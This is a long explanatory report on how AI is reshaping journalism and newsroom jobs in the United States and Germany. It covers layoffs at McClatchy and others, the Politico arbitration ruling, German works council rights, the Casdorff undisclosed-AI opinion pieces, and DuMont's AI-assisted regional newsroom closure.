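| *Washington Post* | About 30% of the newsroom, more than 300 journalists | Sustained losses, fewer subscriptions, less search traffic | AI answers in search engines |
| Associated Press | 20 journalists laid off; 19 video jobs later moved to India | A shift from print to visual journalism; more production staff in India | Not among the stated reasons |
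| Scripps | 268 jobs across the company | Streaming, centralised production, automation | One of the stated reasons |
| USA Today Co. | Number not disclosed | Audience habits, advertising, technology | Only as part of "technology" |
| McClatchy | More than 90 unionised staff | Weak subscriber interest | Denied by an unnamed insider |

Scripps is the employer that comes closest to saying it cut jobs because of AI, but it gave several reasons and didn't say how many of the 268 cuts were due to each. It also said it would move resources from production to field reporting. The AP's video hub in India is an example of offshoring, which publishers could use to cut production costs long before language models existed.

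AI in search engines may eliminate more newsroom jobs than AI in newsroom software. Google now answers many questions with a summary, and readers who are satisfied with it don't click through to the newspaper. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reports that McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, told staff that visits to the company's papers had fallen 40 per cent. He attributed half of the fall to people using AI "answer engines" instead of Google and half to Google's summaries. McClatchy is suing Google's parent company over online advertising, so it is not a neutral source. A Google spokesperson has said the company's AI search features are designed to give people a useful overview while displaying relevant links.

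The *Washington Post* reported a similar loss, nearly 50 per cent of its search traffic in three years, and attributed part of it to generative AI. But lost search traffic can't fully explain newspapers' decline. The *New York Times* faces the same changes in search and has been thriving, largely because it invested in products beyond the news, according to WHYY's *Washington Post says one-third of its staff across all departments*. American newspapers had also been shrinking for two decades, first because they lost classified advertising to the internet and then because readers moved to social media.

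### The work that remains

AI was supposed to reduce dull work for journalists who keep their jobs, but those who use it every day are more likely to say they spend too much time on low-level tasks. The best figures come from the Reuters Institute's British survey, which Ponsford (2025) reports in *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed*. Fifty-nine per cent of daily users made this complaint, compared with 37 per cent of journalists who never used AI. The sample had roughly 270 daily users and 160 non-users, so the 22-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

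People with a lot of routine work have more reason to use AI, so AI didn't necessarily make their work duller. Suppose AI changes nothing, and 90 per cent of people in routine-heavy jobs complain about low-level tasks, against 20 per cent of everyone else. The same gap would appear if 56 per cent of daily users and 24 per cent of non-users had routine-heavy jobs. The difference in jobs would have to be that large to explain the whole gap, so AI may also have made the work duller. A publisher could test this by giving a new tool to half of its desks, chosen at random, and asking all of them the same question before and after.

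Checking AI output could have this effect. Neil Thurman, the British survey's co-author, mentions it among the chores that heavy users feel bogged down by, and several McClatchy journalists said that the Content Scaling Agent had added to their work. Suppose a reporter files four stories a week, and the tool makes three versions of each. At ten minutes a version, she spends two hours a week checking texts that didn't exist before. If the company counts only the hours it would have taken to write those versions by hand, the tool appears to save a lot of time, even though the reporter has lost two hours.

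AI can also make staff feel more closely watched in the work that remains. In May the union at the *New York Times* took legal action over software that it says uses AI to monitor some employees' performance, in breach of their contract. The newspaper told Straight Arrow that the software isn't a surveillance tool and that the paper sets no work quotas.

### How beginners learn the job

Beginners have traditionally transcribed interviews, cut agency copy and written short items from press releases, and AI now does all three. A trainee who writes up the council meeting in Aldbrook, the invented town with the damaged flood wall, gets the mayor's title wrong once and doesn't repeat the mistake. She also learns which councillor to ring. If software drafts the item and an older colleague approves it, no one learns these things, which is how the "Catch-22" in the Norwegian election study would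 begin.

There is little direct evidence from newsrooms. CFi.CN's summary mentions economy-wide studies in which AI has not caused mass unemployment but has affected people early in their careers more than others. At McClatchy, nearly all advertisements for reporters ask that candidates can use AI tools to work more efficiently, so the company expects beginners to arrive with a skill it might once have taught them. None of this measures how many trainee posts have disappeared or how well today's trainees learn.

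Some of the routine work that AI has taken over was poor training. Few people became better reporters by transcribing two hours of tape, and a beginner gains if she spends those hours on the phone instead, but only if the newsroom gives her the time and has someone to teach her. After the September layoffs, the *Bradenton Herald* in Florida had one editor and two reporters left, according to the union, and the *Idaho Statesman* had one editor. A trainee at either paper would have had few people to learn from, with or without AI.

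### Notice clauses and the Politico ruling

American journalists protect their jobs from AI mainly through union contracts. A notice clause requires the employer to tell the union before introducing a new technology, and often to bargain over its effects. If the employer ignores the clause, the union can file a grievance, and if the two sides can't settle it, an outside arbitrator decides. Other clauses restrict uses of AI such as publishing its output without human review or replacing staff.

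The clearest test so far of contract rules on AI involved Politico, whose union contract required 60 days' notice, good-faith bargaining and human oversight. In 2024 the company introduced two AI products without following these rules. One posted live summaries during the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote reports for paying subscribers. The union, which represents about 260 journalists at Politico and E&E News, first filed grievances that August. On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated the notice and oversight provisions, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*.

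According to the union's account in Press Gazette, the arbitrator found that the summaries had appeared high on the home page with factual errors that nobody corrected, and that the 500-word reports cited journalists' work but misinterpreted it. After a dispute of well over a year, and long after the Democratic convention had ended, the NewsGuild-CWA announced that Politico would shut down both products.

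Unions have called the ruling a landmark, and it will probably encourage others to bargain for similar clauses. But it enforced only one contract, and other arbitrators don't have to follow it. Journalists without a union, or whose contract doesn't mention technology, gain no rights from it. The ruling was about how Politico had introduced its AI tools, and nobody had lost a job.

Contract clauses restricting AI did little to prevent layoffs at McClatchy. In July, the company's papers in Idaho and Washington ratified a contract that bars it from using AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists, and from disciplining them for a chatbot's mistakes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (2026). Two months later, McClatchy dismissed 17 journalists covered by the contract. The *Sacramento Bee*'s contract says that introducing AI can't directly lead to layoffs,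 but Ariane Lange, a reporter there, pointed out that the word "directly" leaves the company a lot of room.

To win a case, a union would have to show that software now does a dismissed member's work. This would be fairly easy if McClatchy published AI reports on Boise's city council under the *Statesman*'s name, but nearly impossible if the paper stopped covering the council. Bryan Clark, a columnist the *Statesman* laid off, said the union would watch closely and was ready to go to arbitration.

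Some unions want a more explicit ban on AI layoffs. ProPublica's management refused to agree to one, which was one reason its staff held a one-day strike in April 2026. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) calls it the first authorised strike at a major news organisation in which AI use was one of the issues. A ban would strengthen the union's position, but it would have the same problem as the Idaho contract, because the employer would still be the one stating why it is cutting jobs.

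### What a German works council can do

In German companies with a works council, the elected body that represents staff, employees have these rights by law and don't have to negotiate them in each contract. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz), the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Labour courts read this broadly to include any system that could be used for monitoring. An editorial tool that logs who wrote each prompt and how long they took to review the answer would normally need the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

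Since 2021 the act has also required employers to inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI in the company's workflows. When the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Before a tool is introduced, the council can therefore get the kind of details that the *Sacramento Bee*'s staff lacked.

The strongest of these rights protects people from monitoring, not from losing their jobs. Because the employer couldn't see the data, the Hamburg labour court ruled in January 2024 against a works council that wanted to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts. A works council can use its veto over monitoring to bargain about training or review time, but it can't forbid a publisher to use AI for writing. Publishers also have special protection as companies that shape public opinion (Tendenzschutz), which limits the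 council's rights where they would interfere with editorial freedom. When a publisher closes a department, the council can demand a social plan with severance pay but has no right to negotiate over the closure itself. Most freelancers aren't covered by any of these rights.

*Künstliche Intelligenz und Beschäftigte im Journalismus* (Steinhau, Binder and colleagues, 2024), a study for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, examined how far newsrooms used these rights in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. It draws on interviews conducted between January and March 2024 with 17 journalists, 12 employed and five self-employed, and two representatives of journalists' associations. Most interviewees rated the opportunities of AI as high, and many hoped to hand over repetitive work such as summaries and headlines. But employers had introduced the tools with plenty of activity, little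 strategy and hardly any organised participation by staff. They had mostly written their AI guidelines from the top down, with only a little co-determination.

Steinhau and colleagues concluded that media companies can make full use of AI only if employees and freelancers have a real say in choosing tools and drafting guidelines. They acknowledge that their 19 interviews aren't representative. The study also describes a time when many newsrooms were still experimenting with AI, so it is better evidence of how newsrooms first adopted it than of how German works councils deal with it now.

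### Does automation keep newspapers alive?

Publishers argue that without automation there would often be no newspaper. Some of Steinhau and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that regional media were under great financial pressure, had trouble recruiting and especially needed the efficiency. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* makes the same case for its AI rewrite desk, which covers suburbs the paper had neglected. The argument is strongest in places like these, where the alternative to an AI-drafted item is no item.

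The argument's weakness is that almost all the evidence comes from the publishers making it. *The 184-Year-Old Newspaper Using AI to Write Its Stories* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that the American Press Institute called the *Plain Dealer* editor's defence anecdotal. An extra day of reporting a week should produce results that outsiders can count, such as more original stories from those suburbs or fewer cancelled subscriptions there.

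McClatchy's results give mixed support to the publishers' case. In April the Content Scaling Agent wrote four of the company's five most popular articles, and McClatchy said it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. But revenue was $34 million lower than a year earlier, subscriptions were falling, and by the autumn the company had dismissed far more than 35 reporters.

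Popular AI articles can't easily close a gap of that size. Suppose an article earns $10 in advertising for every thousand views, an invented rate. Then

views needed = $34,000,000 / $10 × 1,000 = 3.4 billion

At one cent per view, a subscriber who pays $100 a year is worth 10,000 views. One article from the AI tool, aimed at people searching for something to do on Memorial Day weekend, reported that the Pennsylvania Military Museum was still closed, which was already clear from the original story. Such an article may attract thousands of visitors without giving any of them a reason to subscribe.

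McClatchy's subscriptions might have fallen faster without AI, but there is no otherwise identical company without AI to compare it with. A fair test would compare similar papers in the same chain, with and without the tool, over a year or two, and count subscribers and reporters as well as clicks. McClatchy introduced its tool at some papers before others, so it may already have part of the data.

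Even real savings from AI don't necessarily pay for journalism. McClatchy went bankrupt in 2020, and the investment firm Chatham Asset Management bought it for $312 million. McClatchy's finance chief, Joe Settineri, told staff in November that debt payments consume much of the company's profit, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). He compared the debt to a mortgage, saying "we have to pay it down or you lose the house". Money that AI saves at McClatchy's *Sacramento Bee* may therefore go to lenders before it pays for reporting.

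## What have German newsrooms built, and what is the German dispute about?

German public broadcasters, a news agency and a non-profit newsroom have mostly used AI to support journalists, while the Cologne publisher DuMont has reorganised its local newspapers around it. The German dispute is about honesty and jobs. In June 2026 the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* suspended its former editor-in-chief as a writer because he had used AI for opinion pieces without saying so. Jobs are in dispute because, three months later, DuMont closed the company that produced its regional pages.

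### Tools for broadcasters, agencies and fact-checkers

Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), the public broadcaster for Bavaria, set up an AI + Automation Lab in 2020, where journalists work with programmers. The team builds tools for the broadcaster and also investigates other people's algorithms. For one investigation, it helped test software that rated job applicants from videos. An actress who gave the same answers each time got different personality scores when she put on glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf.

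Correctiv, the investigative newsroom behind one of the surveys of German media workers, worked with universities in Bochum and Dortmund on noFake, a research project in which AI assists volunteers who check claims. The software helps with the search, but people decide what is true, which is the riskiest step to leave to software. Relying on trained volunteers limits how many claims the project can handle, because they are scarcer than computing time.

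ZDF, a national public broadcaster, plans to use more AI to make its programmes accessible to people with disabilities. Accessible television mostly means subtitles, sign language and audio description for blind viewers. Menschen Machen Medien's *ZDF* (2026) reports that a strategy paper from late September, "Access 2028", sets out how the broadcaster will expand these services by 2028.

Mistakes matter more in a subtitle than in a reporter's transcript. A reporter can listen again to a doubtful line, but a deaf viewer can't use the audio to catch a missing "not". Still, an imperfect subtitle may be the only one available. ZDF could limit the risk by having people check news and political programmes first, where one missing word can reverse a statement.

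The news agency dpa leaves the final decision on AI material to a person, which is sensible because many newspapers print its reports and a mistake can appear in all of them. One of its employees, Kian Badrnejad, contributed to a white paper on the whole German industry. *Prompte Redaktion*, by Burchardt, Schmeier and Schmitt, draws on 2025 interviews with German media companies about how they use AI. All three work for the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and the text opens with the motto that AI is only a tool, "but what a tool!"

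Interviews like these show what companies are trying, but they are weak evidence of what works, because managers describing their own projects have little reason to say much about a tool their staff stopped using. Even a tool that staff request can go unused, as when the Finnish journalists asked for a summary of Telegram posts and then mostly ignored it. A list of German projects would be more useful if it included how many people still used each tool after a year and what errors they had found.

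### Klara Indernach

Germany's best-known artificial author is Klara Indernach, under whose name DuMont's Cologne tabloid *Express* began publishing AI-written articles in 2023. Her initials stand for *künstliche Intelligenz* (artificial intelligence), and her portrait was also made with AI. Her author page explained this to readers who clicked on her name, but anyone who saw only a woman's name and face above an article would naturally take her for a reporter.

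Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger Medien, a DuMont subsidiary, was proud of its AI writer, Klara. World of Print's *AI and robot writer Klara key to Kölner Stadt-Anzeigers future* (2023) quotes Thomas Schultz-Homberg, the company's chief executive at the time, who had just switched off its presses and moved the printing of three newspapers to an outside firm. "This business is under fire, totally under fire", he said. He saw technology as the key to the future of the company, which already used AI for several newsroom tasks, including writing.

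Two later cases involved less planning. In 2025 *Der Spiegel* published an online article that still contained a sentence in which a chatbot offered to rework the text. This showed that nobody had read the final version carefully, but not how much of the article AI had written. In February 2026 ZDF's *heute journal* broadcast AI-made images, a more serious mistake because viewers treat news pictures as evidence.

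### The Casdorff case

Stephan-Andreas Casdorff was editor-in-chief of the *Tagesspiegel* from 2004 to 2018 and later its publisher. In 2026 he was still writing for it as "editor-at-large". *Ex-Chefredakteur Casdorff hat nach KI-Text Schreibverbot im Tagesspiegel* (2026), an article in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit, reports that the Austrian plagiarism researcher Stefan Weber suspected AI had written one of Casdorff's opinion pieces, and that Casdorff admitted using it shortly afterwards.

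On 12 June the *Tagesspiegel* announced that Casdorff would not write for it until further notice. The taz article *Nicht kenntlich gemacht* (2026) reported that he had used AI for several opinion articles. The newspaper took the articles offline while it examined them. Its editors said that AI could simplify and improve some steps of their work but could not take over its core. Their guidelines, which they called binding for everyone, leave judgement, the weighing of information and the writing to authors.

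Casdorff did not dispute this. He said he had made "a huge mistake" and damaged both the newspaper's reputation and his own, according to DW's *AI scandal rocks the German media* (2026). He added that he should have disclosed the use of AI and therefore should not have let the pieces appear.

His apology did not make clear how much of the writing was his. He said that he had used AI "in the texts". The *taz*, a left-wing Berlin daily, reported in its introduction that he had let AI write commentaries, but in the article itself that he had written them with its help. These descriptions imply different degrees of delegation. A columnist who dictates an argument and has a model polish it has still taken a position, but one who only enters a subject and signs the result may not have had an opinion before reading the draft. Only his prompts and drafts could show how much he delegated.

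*Die Zeit* reported on the case the same evening in *»Tagesspiegel« entbindet Editor-at-Large von Aufgaben* (von Eisenhart Rothe, 2026). Above the article, readers could open a summary with a notice that AI had made it and that it might contain errors. According to the summary, it was unclear how the matter had come to light. This use of AI clearly differed from Casdorff's, because a named journalist had written the article and the notice told readers what the software had done.

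### Which rule did he break?

Casdorff probably broke only his employer's rule. The German press code doesn't require a label on AI text, and the EU's labelling requirement took effect only in August, seven weeks after his suspension. Even under that requirement, an opinion piece that a colleague had fact-checked before publication would probably be exempt.

The *Tagesspiegel* could therefore act faster and more strictly than any outside body, but the outcome also depended on the newspaper choosing to have such a rule and to enforce it against a prominent person. Niewendick wrote in the *taz* that the industry still lacked a shared ethic for AI modelled on the press code, and that the Press Council's latest annual report did not mention AI. That slightly understates what the council has done, since its code has covered AI content since 2024. He is right that the code doesn't tell columnists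 how much AI help is too much.

He also said that a journalist under time pressure may be tempted to have a 500-page document summarised in 30 seconds and skip checking the result. Time pressure explains errors in breaking news better than it explains Casdorff's articles, because an opinion piece seldom has to appear within minutes and its author can choose a subject he already knows.

### Was it a scandal?

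Those who thought so mainly argued that readers had been deceived. Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that people buy newspapers for the expertise and perspectives of particular authors, so they could well see opinion pieces secretly written by AI as a deception. This argument doesn't depend on whether the articles were good, because a reader who pays for Casdorff's view of the chancellor doesn't get it if a model supplied the view.

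Katzenberger's second argument is that commentaries help people form opinions, while AI has no values, political position or sense of responsibility. This argument is less convincing, because a person can supply all three by choosing the position, telling the model to argue for it and answering for the result.

Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, set out to demonstrate that on the day of Casdorff's suspension. He published a commentary in Springer's newspaper *Die Welt* that he claimed AI had written entirely. It attacked the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) for deleting a partly AI-written guest article by Mario Voigt, premier of the state of Thuringia. According to Fromm (2026), in *KI im Journalismus*, Döpfner called the deletion a "post-moral crusade" and compared media that resist AI to a stagecoach lobby trying to ban the car. Fromm added that the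 AI came from Google, a company Döpfner used to fight.

Döpfner had prompted the software to write a polemic against the FAZ, so the opinion was his. His experiment is a fair answer to the claim that AI text can't express a person's view, but it doesn't help Casdorff's case, because Döpfner told his readers he had used AI.

| Case | What AI made | Did readers know? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
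| *Express*, 2023 | Articles by "Klara Indernach" | If they opened her author page | DuMont promoted her as a success |
| *Der Spiegel*, 2025 | An unknown share of one article | Only through the leftover sentence | The magazine removed the sentence |
| ZDF, February 2026 | Images in a news report | Not clearly | Apology and stricter rules |
| Voigt in the FAZ, June 2026 | Part of a guest article | No, and nor did the FAZ | The FAZ deleted the article |
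| Casdorff, June 2026 | Part or all of several opinion pieces | No | Articles offline, author suspended |
| Döpfner, June 2026 | A whole commentary, by his account | Yes | It started a debate |

In *Der Geist in der Maschine*, published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, Patrick Viol (2026) argues that human authorship guarantees neither quality nor truth. His example is a BR report on a shop selling "modest fashion", clothes that cover women's bodies in line with Islamic rules. The shop's owner compared women to mobile phones and the clothing to a protective case, and this was reported without criticism. Viol notes that ChatGPT did criticise the report for this.

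He then asked what it means that newspapers had published AI-written opinion pieces at all. He answered that commentary had long ago turned into stock phrases about respect and social cohesion, which a model can easily imitate. He thinks people who demand "real" journalism by real people are judging the speaker when they should judge the text, a habit he compares to populism.

Viol is right that a byline doesn't prove an article is accurate, and his point about stock phrases may explain why nobody at the *Tagesspiegel* seems to have noticed. But one uncritical television report is little evidence of how often people fail, and a model asked to find fault with a report will usually find some. He also doesn't address the deception. A newspaper can decide that AI commentaries are as good as human ones, but it should say so and let subscribers decide whether to pay for them.

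### Can newspapers detect hidden AI?

In the *taz* article *KI-Checker sind auch nicht die Lösung*, Leclere (2026) rejected running every opinion piece through detection software in response to the Casdorff case. Leclere argued that the temptation to use AI has structural causes and needs structural solutions.

A single alarm is also poor evidence against a person who writes a lot. In the audit of American newspapers, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged about one in a thousand opinion pieces written before ChatGPT existed. Suppose a columnist writes 200 pieces a year without any AI. The chance of at least one false alarm is

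1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 = 18 per cent

so among ten honest columnists, one or two would come under suspicion every year. Three or more false alarms in a year would be very unlikely, at about 0.1 per cent. Several flagged articles by the same writer are therefore much stronger evidence than one. Even that calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and a writer whose natural style resembles a model's could set off the software again and again. The error rate also comes from American newspapers, and it may be different for German.

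Nobody had to rely on such a calculation in the Casdorff case, because he confessed. If a columnist denied the accusation, the newspaper would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts, notes or the file's editing history. Asking for these after every alarm would be intrusive, but a newsroom could agree in advance that authors keep them.

In *KI und Journalismus*, Barbara Junge (2026) described the *taz*'s own approach to AI and doubted that readers or colleagues could reliably recognise AI text, although some of her colleagues were sure they could tell from the flow of a text. She concluded that readers simply had to trust the newspaper. However, readers of the *Tagesspiegel* had also trusted their newspaper. Readers have somewhat more to go on when a newspaper publishes its rules and acts publicly on breaches. Katzenberger saw this as the good side of the affair, because it showed that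 newsrooms take their own guidelines seriously.

### Politicians' guest articles

A few days before Casdorff's suspension, it emerged that Voigt's guest article had been partly written by AI. The FAZ said it had learned this only after publication. An expert interviewed by the dpa called the article "poor craft", according to Die Zeit's *«Schlechtes Handwerk»* (2026). The German Journalists' Association (DJV), one of the country's two main journalists' unions, later advised newsrooms not to run politicians' articles that they suspect of being AI-written, in its *Gastbeitrag made by KI*. The advice followed a report in *Der Spiegel* on guest articles by the economics minister, Katherina Reiche.

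Defenders of politicians who use AI to draft articles can reply that politicians have always had speechwriters. Few readers think a minister drafts every article alone, and what counts is that the minister stands behind it. If a human assistant's draft is acceptable, it is hard to explain why an AI model's draft is not, as long as the politician has read and approved it.

A politician's ghostwriter differs from a model in two ways. If a ghostwriter writes "the state has built 40 schools", an editor can ask where the figure came from, while a model may have made it up. A ghostwriter also knows the politician's record and will hesitate to contradict it. These are reasons for a newspaper to check the facts in an AI-written article more carefully, but they don't show that the article deceives anyone about the politician's views.

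"Suspicion" is also a risky test, because editors could apply it to politicians they dislike and detection software will sometimes be wrong. Katzenberger proposes requiring every guest author to state whether and how they used AI, which would be fairer. She adds that editors can't rely on the answer alone and have to adapt their own checks. They have good reason to adapt them, since most of the flagged opinion writers in the American audit were occasional contributors.

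The FAZ made it harder for any voters who want to hold a state premier to his promise when it deleted the article containing it. A newspaper could instead leave such an article online with a note on how it was produced, so that readers learn about both the promise and the AI. The *Tagesspiegel* had better grounds for taking down Casdorff's articles, because it needed time to find out whether anything in them was false.

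### DuMont closes its regional newsroom

The dispute over jobs is sharpest in Cologne. On 13 August 2026 Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger Medien announced that it would completely reorganise the production of its regional editions from 1 October. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Print sichern, das Digitale ausbauen* (2026) presents the change as a way to secure the printed newspaper and expand the company's digital products. The work had belonged to the Rheinische Redaktionsgemeinschaft, a subsidiary that had reported on five districts around Cologne for the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* and the *Kölnische Rundschau* since 2014.

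The closure eliminated the jobs of 63 local editors and 12 secretaries, or 57 full-time posts. Digital "Regio-Teams" at another subsidiary now produce the regional pages. AI is supposed to automate their workflows and prepare articles for print, the electronic edition and new apps. These details come from *Ein unwürdiges Ende* (Blümel, 2026), an article in the magazine of the DJV's North Rhine-Westphalia branch, which opposed the closure.

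Blümel quotes an awkward statement by Hannibal DuMont Schütte, a member of the publisher's owning family. In a September supplement for the newspaper's 150th anniversary, he predicted that local roots would become even more important because they provide information that an AI can't have, and he called local reporting the company's unique selling point. The 63 editors, about 12 or 13 for each district, were the people who collected that information.

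The first results were not encouraging. In early October the *Rhein-Sieg-Anzeiger*, the regional edition for the area around Siegburg, reported that a school had moved its classroom into a stable for a teaching programme with horses. The large photograph, from the news agency dpa, showed five chickens. According to the caption, looking after chickens had also been part of the programme.

Schneider (2026) found this story for the media-criticism site Übermedien and, in *„Mogelpackung“*, considers the picture the smaller of its problems. She reports that "Digital Content Specialists" now use AI to help gather regional subjects and texts, and judges that the results are mostly neither journalistic nor local. A reporter who visited the stable would have photographed a horse, but the story used an agency picture of chickens. The caption is the most revealing detail, because even if the picture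 is genuine, someone or something had to write a sentence connecting it with the school.

One article doesn't give an error rate, because a critic looking for bad examples will find some at any newspaper. This article also dates from the first days of a new system. A fair test would compare random samples of regional articles from September and November, counting the errors and the people quoted who had spoken to the newspaper directly. The second count may matter more, because an error-free article can still contain nothing beyond a press release.

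### Did AI cost the Cologne journalists their jobs?

Menschen Machen Medien cited media reports suggesting that AI played a part in the decision, and the dpa's *Umbau bei Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger Medien trifft 57 Vollzeitstellen* reported that AI and digital teams were to replace existing structures. AI is more closely linked to the job cuts at DuMont than at McClatchy, because DuMont plans to use AI in the work that the dismissed journalists used to do, while McClatchy's rewriting tool still needed reporters' articles.

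That doesn't prove the company would have kept them without AI. DuMont had already been saving money by merging newsrooms. In an earlier round of cuts, junge Welt reported, the *Kölnische Rundschau* dismissed its own newsroom of 50 people and was to fill its pages with material from the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* and other DuMont newsrooms. Sharing articles between newspapers doesn't require AI. Most likely, falling income made DuMont want to cut costs, and AI allowed it to cut further while still filling the regional pages.

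The consequences are greater in Cologne than they would be in a city with several competing publishers. *DuMont-Verlag und Journalismus in Köln* (Grimberg, 2026) describes DuMont's dominance of the city's media. The two newspapers had shared regional coverage since 2014, so AI didn't end the competition between them. But because one team supplies both, a resident of Siegburg who doubts a story in one newspaper is unlikely to learn more from the other.

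### What unions and publishers want

The dju, the journalists' union within the service union ver.di, has published five points on the use of AI. In October its federal director, Danica Bensmail, stated the main principle, which is that publishers may use AI only as far as binding agreements with their newsrooms allow. She said that publishers who use it without rules or override existing agreements devalue journalistic work. After the Cologne announcement, the union also called for more transparency about the job cuts.

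Such agreements would help people who still have jobs, for instance by limiting how many AI drafts an editor has to approve in a day. The strongest objection is that they would not have prevented the closure, since DuMont shut a subsidiary and gave its work to another company, which a rule about AI would not forbid. To protect jobs, an agreement would also have to cover closures and transfers of work, and publishers in financial difficulty would resist that much more than a rule about checking drafts.

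The publishers' association BDZV mainly wants firm commitments on press funding from the federal government. It also wants a "press check" of how new laws would affect newspapers. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Presseförderung mit Journalismus-Check* (2026), ver.di supports funding for journalism and new digital products but wants every recipient to pass a "journalism check". Neither organisation's demands are specifically about AI, but whoever runs a journalism check would have to decide whether a regional edition assembled with AI counts as journalism, and Cologne would be an early test.

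The case for the BDZV's approach is that a publisher without income can't employ anyone, whatever the rules on AI. But the disappointing revenue results in the association's own survey with Retresco give less reason to hope that AI will supply that income. *Leeres Wort des Reichen Pflicht* (2026), an opinion piece in the union's magazine Menschen Machen Medien, accuses publishers of posing as rescuers of democracy in speeches while merging newsrooms. That charge fits DuMont's anniversary supplement well, but it would be less fair to a small publisher that merged two newsrooms to avoid closing both.

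A public subsidy could align the two sides' interests if the government paid it per employed journalist, because a publisher would then lose part of it with every dismissal. With a fixed sum per newspaper, a publisher would earn more by replacing reporters with AI, since its costs would fall and its subsidy would stay the same. At a hypothetical €10,000 a year per post, the 57 posts in Cologne would have brought DuMont €570,000 a year. That would probably cover only a small part of their wages, so it might delay such a closure without preventing it. The government would also have to define who counts as a journalist, which job titles such as "Digital Content Specialist" would make difficult.

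### Who can enforce the rules in Germany?

German journalism has more supervisory bodies than journalism in most countries, but none of them could have decided both the Casdorff and the Cologne cases. The Press Council deals with published articles and can only issue reprimands. It could examine the caption about the chickens if someone complained, but it has no say over how many reporters DuMont employs.

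State media authorities license and supervise private broadcasters. Since 2020 they have also been able to act against some online news outlets that ignore journalistic standards and don't belong to the Press Council's system or a similar body. They therefore mostly can't act against the *Tagesspiegel* and the Cologne newspapers over journalistic standards. Meyer, the head of the Saarland authority, supports AI labels.

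The main argument against giving these authorities more power is that it could threaten press freedom. To find out whether an editor checked an AI draft, officials would have to see the newsroom's drafts and records, which might reveal confidential sources. German media authorities are independent of the government, but many journalists would prefer a weak council of their own to an effective authority. As a possible compromise, publishers could keep a simple record of who checked an article and for how long, and show it only in response to a specific complaint.

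Public broadcasters have their own supervisory councils and get most of their money from a compulsory household contribution. This funding lets them build a subtitle system that will never earn money, which a regional publisher can hardly afford to do. It also makes their mistakes politically damaging, because everyone who pays for *heute journal*, including people who never watch it, can object to artificial images in it.

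Works councils had the most direct interest in Cologne, but they can't stop an employer from closing a whole operation. Section 613a of the German Civil Code may also matter in such cases, because it generally lets employees keep their jobs when a business passes to a new owner or another company in the same group. A court therefore has to decide whether the new company is continuing the old business. If AI changes the work enough to count as a new business, the journalists who did it before have no right to move to the new company.
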